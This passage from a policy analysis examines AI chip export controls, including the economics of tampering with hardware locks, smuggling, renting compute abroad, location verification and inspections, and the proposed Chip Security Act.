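The loss can include fines, seized chips, prison for employees and suppliers who refuse further orders.

The chance of being caught grows with time. In an invented example, inspectors have a 10% chance each year of discovering that a chip's owner has tampered with it, and the owner then loses $40,000 per chip. The chance of escaping detection for four years is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%, so the chance of being caught is 34%. This adds about $13,800 to the expected cost of each chip.

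The expected penalty is smaller if much of the loss is the chip itself. Suppose the $40,000 consists of a $10,000 fine and a $30,000 chip that loses its value evenly over the four years. An owner caught in the fourth year loses little beyond the fine, so the expected penalty falls to about $8,900.

How much the penalty matters depends on the attacker's next-best route. The attack in the earlier example costs $100 million to develop and $2,000 per chip. If the next-best route costs an extra $20,000 per chip and carries no penalty, adding $13,800 per chip to the cost of tampering raises the break-even point from 5,600 chips to about 23,600. If the next-best route is smuggling at the early November 2026 price, the break-even point rises only from about 800 chips to about 900.

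Large attackers are also easier to catch. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that if inspectors test one in every 1,000 chips leaving the factory, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. The chance is just under 10% with 100 compromised chips and over 99.99% with 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to chips already in use. So a large attacker can spread the development cost over more chips, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find a compromised one, and they will then check the rest.

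A government can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. Catching offenders costs more than fining them, so Becker concludes that, if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. That policy works badly against a shell company set up for a single order, because the company has few assets to lose. Becker also cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment. These studies are weak evidence about companies and governments because they covered crimes such as robbery and car theft.

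### The signs each route leaves

| Route | Possible signs | Who may notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Broken seal, unexplained shutdown, missed report | Manufacturer or inspectors | Within a day for a daily report, otherwise at the next inspection |
| Smuggling | Unusual trade flows, false papers, chip that has moved or gone silent | Customs, export officials, manufacturer | In transit or months later |
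| Renting abroad | Billing records, power use, network traffic | Data-centre operator | During the job |
| Domestic chips | Factory output, new data centres | Intelligence agencies, treaty inspectors | Over months |
| Better algorithms | Publications, researchers changing their habits | Rivals, intelligence agencies | Often only when the model appears |
| Distillation | Many accounts sending similar queries | The original model's developer | During the campaign |
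| Stolen weights | Break-in, terabytes of data leaving | The developer's security staff | During the theft, or never |

Some of these routes are legal, so an attacker caught using them may face no penalty. A Chinese company that buys Huawei chips breaks no US rule that a chip's controls enforce, although a treaty could change that. Legal routes also limit what penalties can achieve. If smuggling saves a buyer $10,000 per chip over the cheapest legal route, an expected penalty of that amount is enough to make the buyer switch, and a larger one has no further effect.

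To detect tampering, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send frequent "all OK" signals, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. An attacker might switch a chip off to work on it unobserved. To make this harder, Petrie and Aarne would have each chip record when it loses power, and inspectors would ask the owner to explain any periods without power.

Location checks can expose smuggling even when they can't find the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a chip that reports a location in the middle of the Pacific Ocean. A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to hide how far it has moved, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that long delays make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe.

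Operators of rented chips can see the most. Ansari reports that software using measurements such as power and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between operators. One analysis Ansari cites found that a developer could in theory have trained BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, in 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> calculations each.

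### From an alarm to a penalty

A sign of tampering deters an attacker only if someone is likely to act on it. Suppose a regulator gets an alarm for 60% of the chips that owners tamper with, investigates half of the alarms, and punishes the owner in a third of those investigations. The chance of a penalty is then 10%. Getting an alarm for every tampered chip would raise it to about 17%, but investigating every alarm would raise it to 20%. These figures are invented, but AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as badly underfunded, so hiring more investigators may deter more tampering than better seals would.

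Alarms also have innocent causes. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that a failed check could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A cheat can always blame a malfunction if inspectors excuse every doubtful result, but treating every error as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to find the common errors in advance and agree on how much more the owner must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

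Even a correct alarm may come too late. If inspectors visit at unpredictable times, once a year on average, they have about a 24% chance of arriving during a 100-day training run. If they average one visit a month, the chance is about 96%. A broken seal will still be broken at the next visit, so the inspectors will probably catch the attacker eventually. By then the attacker may have copied the finished weights to other machines, and seizing the chips won't recover those copies.

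A remote response would be faster. If nobody can verify a chip's location, IAPS suggests disabling the chip or slowing its connections to other chips until the owner explains why. This depends on the chip's controls still working, so it can stop a smuggler who has moved a chip with its controls intact, but not an attacker who has already removed them.

### How much the owner fears detection

CNAS's distinction between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings matters here because the same detection system can deter one owner but not another.

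In a minimally adversarial setting, a typical owner is a company with foreign customers and suppliers. It may want to avoid a rule, but it has a lot to lose. The Korean news site inews24 reported that the US government put Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on an export control list in November 2026. Losing its chip supply could cost a cloud company far more than a fine. IAPS thinks that even GPS, which a cheat can fake with about $200 of equipment, is probably secure enough against a company very worried about being caught.

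In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will cheat if it can keep the cheating secret. One example is a government that has signed a treaty limiting AI training and wants others to believe it is complying. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't care who knows it is cheating. For example, a state might have the chips on its own soil and refuse to admit inspectors.

The next table compares these three owners using invented figures. Before any penalty, tampering costs $12,000 per chip, smuggling $20,000 and renting $25,000. Over four years, the chance of being caught is 34% for tampering and 10% for smuggling. Tampering is riskier because it faces new inspections every year, while most of the risk in smuggling comes during transit. The company rents legally, without penalty. If the covert government rents, there is a 60% chance that the foreign operator will expose it.

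| Owner | Loss per chip if caught | Tampering | Smuggling | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with foreign business | $200,000 | $80,800 | $40,000 | **$25,000** |
| Government cheating in secret | $40,000 | $25,800 | **$24,000** | $49,000 |
| State acting openly | None | **$12,000** | $20,000 | $25,000 |

The cheapest route, in bold, and the amount of tamper resistance the defender needs both depend on the owner. The open state prefers smuggling only if tampering itself costs at least $20,000 per chip. For the covert government, about $10,200 is enough, because the expected penalty adds the rest of the cost. For the company, the penalty alone is enough, provided that the company can't tamper without leaving traces.

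Cankaya similarly argues that random checks can be enough against a covert attacker, because it fails if the defender catches it once. An open attacker can keep trying until something works. The covert attacker's main advantage is that it can practise on copies of the monitoring system in private and use only the attacks that have worked reliably.

Under a treaty, no court can fine a great power, and the penalty is mostly that its rivals stop complying too. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals who have agreed to restrict AI development. If one discovers that the other is cheating, both abandon the agreement and race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth *W*, the chance that the race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and the first to cheat otherwise wins with probability *p*, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

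*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above 74%. If the other side discovers the cheating quickly, the cheater gains only a small head start and *p* stays near 50%, so the agreement holds. But if *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and even a short delay in detection could make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. Because the model treats the two as equally bad, it probably makes cheating look less attractive than it is.

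### When inspections can replace tamper resistance

Where inspectors can visit from time to time, tamper evidence could be far cheaper than tamper resistance. Suppose a country has 100,000 governed chips, and inspectors examine 100 of them each year, chosen at random, at $5,000 each. Over four years, the inspections would cost $2 million, or $20 per governed chip. Hardening that added $1,000 to the price of each chip would cost $100 million. If the owner had tampered with 1,000 of the chips, the inspectors would have a 98% chance of examining at least one of those over the four years.

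This assumes inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical testing for critical hardware. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper protection works in practice, and described adding it to the most advanced AI chips at a reasonable cost as an unsolved problem. If inspectors in the example recognised only half of the damaged chips they examined, their chance of catching the owner in a given year would fall from 63% to 39%.

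Inspectors also have to examine the right chips. In the Supermicro case, smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas, so counting servers isn't enough. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors could then ask to see a specific chip from the registry, and its owner would have to explain if it was missing.

No seal will reveal that someone has stolen a signing key or attacked the chip through its software, so the defender still has to make both difficult, however good the inspections are.

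Cankaya doubts that seals alone will ever give full assurance against a highly capable state, and would add cameras, sensors and perhaps guards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that this kind of on-site access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Better locks would take years to reach most chips, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in existing data centres now, provided the owners let them in.

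### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Ansari argues that governments should judge chip controls by the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency compares countries' accounts of their material with what its inspectors find, though it can't make diversion impossible. A chip registry with inspections could do much the same. Counting chips should be easier in one respect, since each can have its own serial number, while nuclear material may be a powder or a liquid.

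Ansari also lists ways the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with radiation sensors. The nuclear system took decades to build. And model weights, unlike uranium, can be in several places at once.

The IAEA inspects countries with their consent, which is the biggest difficulty in applying the comparison to today's export controls. China has not agreed to let US inspectors look for smuggled chips in its data centres, so for China the comparison describes a possible future treaty. Inspections are more realistic in countries such as Malaysia, which want to keep buying chips and have already let US officials in.

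Even with a treaty, inspectors mostly see the sites a country declares. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites, as they have for secret nuclear facilities. Agencies could search satellite images for unexplained buildings or notice AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Ansari adds that infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, but he found no study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other computing as AI training.

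North Korea shows that a country may go ahead with a weapons program even when it knows it will be detected. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its nuclear site at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. The agency knew at once, and other governments had almost four years to respond, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A state that already had a way to unlock its chips could expel chip inspectors and finish a 100-day training run, leaving other governments little more than three months to respond.

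## Which route sets the benchmark at small and large scale?

So far the benchmark has been the cost of the cheapest route other than tampering. That works for a buyer whose whole order one route can fill. But every route has limited capacity, and most become more expensive as buyers use them more, so a large buyer has to use several at once, and its benchmark is the cost of the last unit it needs.

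### The cost of the last unit

In an invented example, renting can supply 20,000 H100-equivalents at $5,000 each, smuggling 50,000 at $20,000, and domestic chipmakers any number at $40,000. All these costs are on top of the ordinary price.

| Units needed | Rented | Smuggled | Domestic | Average extra cost | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
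| 100,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | $23,000 | $40,000 |

If tampering costs $30,000 per unit, only the largest buyer tampers. It still rents 20,000 units and smuggles 50,000, but it unlocks 30,000 chips instead of buying domestic ones, which saves $300 million. A defender who compared the tampering cost with this buyer's average cost of $23,000 would wrongly conclude that the lock was strong enough.

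Even if a lock doesn't stop this buyer, it can make the compute much more expensive. If tampering cost only $10,000 per chip, the buyer would rent 20,000 units and unlock 80,000 chips, for $900 million in total. At $30,000 per chip, it would pay $2 billion.

Limited rental capacity also lowers the break-even point for an attack that is expensive to develop. The earlier attack costs $100 million plus $2,000 per chip. It saves $3,000 per chip compared with renting at $5,000, so it would pay for itself after about 33,300 chips if renting were unlimited. But only 20,000 chips can be rented, and the attack saves $18,000 on each chip beyond that, so it pays for itself after about 22,200.

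The example gives each route a fixed price, but in practice a large order can raise the price of every unit in it. Suppose 10,000 smuggled units would cost $20,000 extra each, but ordering 11,000 would raise the extra cost to $21,000 for every unit. The total extra cost would rise from $200 million to $231 million, so the last 1,000 units would effectively cost $31,000 extra each. Tampering at $25,000 per unit would be worthwhile for those 1,000, even though smuggling adds only $21,000 per unit.

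Even a small buyer has to pay more if other buyers have already filled the cheap routes. After the US restricted remote access in November 2026, customers who couldn't buy B300s turned to renting them inside China, and the rent there rose almost 10% in about two weeks, 方 reports. When smuggled chips became scarce in June, buyers bid up older models and converted gaming cards, according to James.

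A buyer can combine routes only if its work can be split up. Ten separate copies of a chatbot can run on ten kinds of chip in ten places, but a training run that needs 60,000 linked chips can't easily use a mixture. In the example, only domestic chipmakers could supply that many together, so the benchmark would be $40,000 per unit for all 60,000 units.

### How much each route can supply

Chinese companies already combine routes. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst put China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chips and estimated cloud access, and another put it at 2.8 million by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do.

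Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. If each H100 and its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that would be over a million H100-equivalents.

Trade statistics help show how fast the route grew. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade, which would buy about 360,000 H100-equivalents if it were all spent on B300 servers at $550,000 each. The customs category includes ordinary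 servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many contained AI chips.

One seller can supply only a small part of this. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among server sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips, though CNAS considers the data unreliable.

The rented total is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is over three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China has, so the true figure is probably much closer to the lower one. ServerNews cites an estimate of 1 million for 2026 and a forecast, made before the November rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

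Estimates of China's domestic production also differ. The Institute for Progress (2026) calculated in March that the US could allow sales of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, and that this was about four times what China could make in the year. That implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI estimates 880,000.

### The routes side by side

The next table compares the routes by their extra cost per H100-equivalent over three years, relative to legally bought B300s. M marks a figure based on a quoted price or direct observation, E marks an estimate or judgement, and U marks an unknown. "Secret" means hidden from foreign companies and governments.

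The table's rental price is the US rate for a B300, which 方 reports fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, or $3.20 per H100-equivalent. The older H100 was slightly cheaper, at $2.73 an hour in an October price list in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The figure for Huawei's 950PR assumes the same server and running costs as for the 950DT.

| Route | Extra cost | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Delay | Secret? | Suitable work |
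|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting up to the limit at each site | $49,000 (M) | 750 per site (M), number of sites U | Days (E) | No (E) | Serving models, experiments (E) |
| Larger leases | U since November | 670,000 to 9 million before November (E) | U | No (E) | Training and serving (E) |
| Licensed H200s | $11,000 (E) | Up to 1 million (E) | U since shipments stopped | Partly (E) | Training and serving (E) |
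| Huawei 910C and 950PR | $23,000–47,000 (E) | 720,000 in 2026 (E) | U | Yes (E) | Mostly serving (E) |
| Huawei 950DT | $114,000 (E) | 160,000 in 2026 (E) | About 8 months to make (E) | Yes (E) | Serving, perhaps training (E) |
| Smuggled B300s | $136,000 (M) | About 360,000 in 2026 (E) | 4–8 weeks in September (M) | Yes (E) | Training and serving (E) |
| Better algorithms | U | Reduces the chips needed, amount U | U | Yes (E) | Reaching a fixed goal (E) |
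| Downloaded open model | Free, plus chips to run it (M) | Unlimited copies (M) | None (M) | Yes (E) | What the model can already do (E) |
| Stolen model | U | One model per theft (E) | Up to years (E) | Until someone notices (E) | What the model can already do (E) |

The cheapest chips in the table are hard to get. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, and Huawei is running out of foreign memory for the 910C. A large buyer will buy as many of these chips as it can and then turn to a more expensive option, and that option sets its benchmark.

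### A small group that wants one model

A group that only needs to use a good model can download one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and run it on a single server. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for another open model.

Renting sets this group's benchmark. Renting a B300 server costs about $42,000 a month at the US rate, which over three years is about $880,000 more than owning one legally. This is the most reliable of the three answers because the price is public and one server is far below the legal limit. A group in China might find Huawei chips for less, which would lower the benchmark further.

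If no operator will accept the group as a customer, its benchmark rises to the price of a smuggled server, which is about $2.5 million above the US price. Stan reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he sells such servers to Russians and Iranians as well as to Chinese buyers.

### A large company

A Chinese AI company that wanted another 50,000 H100-equivalents early in 2026 would probably have rented them. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access as "a path of least resistance". Large leases were available. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that Tencent had secured 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. That is about 34,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 45 times the limit that now applies to each data centre.

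A lease of that size now needs a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider applications case by case, so some may succeed. But suppliers have become cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At $3 an hour each, that would have paid to lease about 160,000 H100-equivalents for three years.

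Licensed purchases wouldn't replace the newest rented chips even if Nvidia resumed shipments. The January terms cover only chips that score below 21,000 points, according to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), and a B300 scores over 36,000.

The company's benchmark now depends on whether it is training or serving models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and serve them from abroad. For serving, the company can rent small blocks of compute at many sites for an extra $49,000 or so per H100-equivalent. It would need at least 67 sites to get 50,000 H100-equivalents, and it would have to keep the sites separate. Even a chatbot service that sends each user to the least busy site might exceed the limit, because Morrison Foerster lists workload balancing as one of the links between sites.

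For training, the 950DT probably sets the benchmark, at about $114,000. The company would need 100,000 of them, almost a third of Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, which suggests that they prefer these to smuggled chips. But they may also be avoiding the legal risk of smuggling, so this is only weak evidence that the 950DT is cheaper to use.

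One legal gap could greatly lower the benchmark. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They would pay the ordinary price for chips. Nobody has published how much capacity they could get this way, and a company that relied on it would risk losing access if Congress changed the law.

### A state programme

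A state that wants 50,000 H100-equivalents for secret work can't rent them from foreign operators, but it can smuggle chips through its own network, buy Huawei chips or take chips from companies.

The state's own smugglers could get some chips for far less than the market price. But if bringing in more were easy, competition would have pushed that price far below $136,000. So the state's network probably can't bring in many more either, unless it can bribe or protect people whom private smugglers can't.

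The chips are already in the country, though. ChinaTalk estimates that 50,000 chips are less than 2% of China's computing power. If the state takes them from companies, the cost to the country is what those companies pay to replace them. They might rent small blocks abroad for an extra $49,000, or buy 950DTs for an extra $114,000. The $114,000 figure is the best guess for the state's benchmark, because the cheaper options may already be full, but it is the least certain of the three.

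A much larger programme might have no usable benchmark. Supplying 2 million H100-equivalents would take Huawei's entire production more than two years by Epoch AI's estimate, or eight years by the Institute for Progress's. Putting that much computing power in one place would be harder still. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's main AI site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

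If a million governed H200s were sold legally in China, such a state would be tempted to unlock them. No other route could supply as much compute in time, so the state would compare the cost of unlocking the chips with the value of their compute.

### Doubling and halving the uncertain figures

The next table shows the affected route's new extra cost when one figure changes and the others stay the same. Before any change, the extra cost is $49,000 for renting, $114,000 for the 950DT and $136,000 for smuggling.

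| Figure | If halved | If doubled | Change in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent | $7,000 | $133,000 | Doubling makes renting more expensive than the 950DT |
| Price of a smuggled B300 server | $53,000 | $303,000 | Halving makes smuggling cheaper than the 950DT |
| Utilisation of the 950DT, now 30% | $266,000 | $38,000 | Halving makes the 950DT the most expensive, doubling the cheapest |
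| Price of a 950DT card | $65,000 | $214,000 | Doubling makes the 950DT the most expensive |

Renting remains the small group's best option in most of these cases, but its benchmark varies from $7,000 to $133,000 depending on the rent. The large company's best route for training changes more easily. A smuggled server would match the 950DT if it cost only about 13% less, and its price has moved by more than that within a month. If the 950DT's utilisation fell below about 26%, smuggling would be cheaper even at the current price.

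The company's training benchmark never exceeds $136,000 in these tests, because the company can turn to smugglers if the 950DT falls short. But the benchmark drops to $53,000 if the price of smuggled servers halves. Because the benchmark is the lowest of several uncertain costs, a single low cost can reduce it, but it rises only if all of them turn out high. The figures here are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, as long as the routes have enough capacity.

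Capacity can matter more than price. If Huawei makes only half as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects, DeepSeek's planned data centre could take them all, and the company would have to go to smugglers for its 50,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2,800 B300 servers, and resellers in Shenzhen say they have none left.

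## Do chip locks and export enforcement strengthen each other?

A company in Shanghai that buys a smuggled B300 today can switch it on and use it. If the chip needed an operating licence, the company would also have to break the lock that enforces it. Smuggling and tampering would then be two steps on the same route, and the company would bear the cost of both.

Breaking a lock and smuggling a chip can also be separate routes to compute. An attacker might lawfully buy a locked chip and break the lock, or have an older chip without a lock smuggled in. It will pay for only the cheaper of the two.

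### When the costs compete and when they add up

Suppose an attacker can tamper with a lawfully bought chip for an extra $15,000, buy a smuggled chip without a lock for an extra $20,000, or rent compute for an extra $25,000. The next table shows what happens if the government raises the cost of tampering, smuggling or both to $40,000.

| Change | Tampering | Smuggling | Renting | Attacker pays | Increase |
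|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | – |
| Stronger lock | $40,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Stricter enforcement | $15,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | None |
| Both | $40,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

Chip locks and export enforcement are what economists call complements, because each is worth more when the other is in place. Stricter enforcement alone does not raise the attacker's cost, but with a strong lock it adds $5,000. It cannot add more than that because the attacker would rent compute instead.

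Now suppose the law bars the attacker from buying the chip, and every chip has a lock. Smuggling a chip would cost $20,000 and tampering with it another $15,000, for a total of $35,000. Renting costs $25,000, so the lock is stronger than it needs to be. If the lock cost only $5,000 to break, the two routes would cost the same. If enforcement raised the cost of smuggling to $23,000, a lock that cost $2,000 to break would be enough. Here the measures are substitutes, because each dollar that enforcement adds to the cost of smuggling reduces the required cost of breaking the lock by a dollar.

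Chip locks and export enforcement can strengthen each other even on a single route, because attempts to break the lock ruin some chips and enforcement raises the price of replacing them. If a quarter of attempts destroy the chip, a lawful buyer who paid $30,000 per chip loses $10,000 in ruined chips for each one successfully unlocked. A buyer who paid smugglers $50,000 per chip loses about $16,700. Enforcement therefore adds about $6,700 to the cost of breaking the same lock.

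### The lowest dike

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On his imaginary island, each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods everyone through the lowest one. Nobody gains by building a dike higher than the lowest of their neighbours' dikes.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied this idea to computer systems. When a system is only as reliable as its weakest link, the participant with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level of effort for everyone. Adding participants makes the system less reliable, because one of them may have even less to gain.

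Chip controls also involve many participants, including chip designers, server makers, cloud companies and the customs services of transit countries. Some have little to gain from stopping smugglers. Nvidia earns as much from a chip that ends up in Shenzhen as from one that stays in Malaysia, unless the diversion leads to fines, reputational damage or new regulation.

The comparison with dikes fails when one government controls several of the defences. That government doesn't have to wait for others to act and can order companies to do their part, so its problem is how to divide a budget. In the example, it could raise the cost of tampering by $10,000 and the cost of smuggling by $5,000, so that both cost as much as renting. It can also strengthen two defences with one measure, since a lock on every exported chip affects both lawful buyers and smugglers.

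The United States can obstruct only some of an attacker's routes to compute, though. It can regulate Nvidia and make renting compute abroad harder, as it did with its November 2026 rule, but it can't set the price of a Huawei chip.

### Chips already sold without locks

The cost of breaking a lock adds to the cost of smuggling only if smugglers can't get chips without locks. At present, none of the chips they get have locks. An attacker who wants 100,000 H100-equivalents needs less than half a percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

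Suppose every new chip had a lock from tomorrow. In the example, a smuggled new chip would cost an extra $35,000, including tampering, but a smuggled older chip would still cost only an extra $20,000. The attacker would buy older chips for as long as they were available. If they became scarce, sellers could raise their markup to almost $25,000 before the attacker would rent instead. The new locks would therefore also make old chips more valuable.

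Software could bring some of the older chips under control. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie says that Nvidia's chips already contain the key needed for location tracking. But the owner has to install the software, and an owner who plans to sell to smugglers has a reason not to.

### How a location check works in practice

The basic check measures how long a chip takes to answer a known server. A working system needs many of these servers, which IAPS calls landmarks, and several further steps.

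The landmarks first measure how long signals take to travel between them. The distances between them are known, so they can plot distance against delay and draw a curve that lies above about 95% of the results. The curve gives a likely maximum distance for any delay, which is usually much shorter than the distance light could have travelled in that time. The landmarks have to repeat this regularly because network conditions change.

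The chip then proves its identity to one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to other landmarks near the declared site. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor does it for them. The processor must pass on only messages that the AI chip has signed. If the processor could sign them itself, the owner could leave it in Malaysia and send the AI chip to China.

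Each landmark measures the delay several times, typically 20, and uses the shortest, since congestion can only make a signal slower. Each result gives a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. If one landmark places a chip within 200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and another within 150 kilometres of Singapore, the chip is in or near southern Malaysia.

IAPS cites research that achieved a location accuracy of about 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border.

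Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines signal delay with other data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Transformer notes that satellite navigation signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre, although IAPS suggests that owners could install antennas at sites near a border.

A smuggler can fake the answers to a location check, keep the chip offline, or let the check fail and accept the consequences. The check raises the cost of smuggling only by the cost of the cheapest option. Suppose it costs $5 million to set up a front company that can pass Nvidia's vetting, and each order is for 2,000 chips. The front company costs $250 per chip if it can place ten orders before anyone notices, but $2,500 per chip if a failed location check exposes it after the first order. The check has then added $2,250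 per chip, and making it harder to fake would add nothing, because the smuggler is letting it fail.

To do more, officials would have to make front companies harder to set up or punish the people behind them. The alternative is to turn the location check into a lock, so that the chip stops working when the check fails.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton led the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. American Compass, a conservative think tank that also supports it, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026.

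The March version would require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip exported from the United States, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department can choose between several kinds:

| Mechanism | What it involves | How a smuggler might get around it |
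|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone counts the chips at the approved site | Set up replicas, or return the chips for the visit |
| Attestation | A trusted company confirms that it can account for its chips | Bribe or deceive the company's staff |
| Location check | A server times the chip's replies | Fake the replies, or abandon the front company |

Commerce may also accept other mechanisms that work well enough. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The replicas in the Supermicro case show that smugglers would probably prepare.

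She also compares the deadlines with those in the original bill, all counted from the day it becomes law unless the table says otherwise:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

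If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until the end of 2030.

In June, Huizenga offered a revised text for the House's defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives Commerce 210 days to recommend mechanisms and 270 days to propose rules, but keeps the one-year deadline for the final rule. It is weaker than the March version in some respects. Under the March version, the rule had to include reports of diversion or tampering, but under the amendment Commerce "may" require them. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much, a waiver was in the interest of national security, and Commerce's other powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips.

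The June text would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, blocks on use outside a permitted area, or physical hardware changes for location checks. A smuggled chip that failed its location check would therefore keep working. The bill would make smuggling riskier, but the buyer in China would still not have to break a lock to use the chip.

The requirements also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States. The servers in the October indictment allegedly left from Los Angeles, and an exporter in that position would have to add a mechanism when shipping them. If it described the AI servers as ordinary computers, officials might never know the mechanism was missing. The requirements also wouldn't cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

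One provision would require Commerce to estimate, within two years and then annually for three more, what it would cost to defeat the stronger mechanisms "at-scale". This estimate would help fill a gap in the evidence on tampering, and it is close to the cost per chip in the break-even formula. Commerce could put the details in a classified annex.

### Its place in the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so including the Chip Security Act in it would greatly improve that act's chances. In July 2026 the Senate planned to add the act and two other chip bills to the NDAA, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office. Semafor reported that the White House still opposed all three bills in August.

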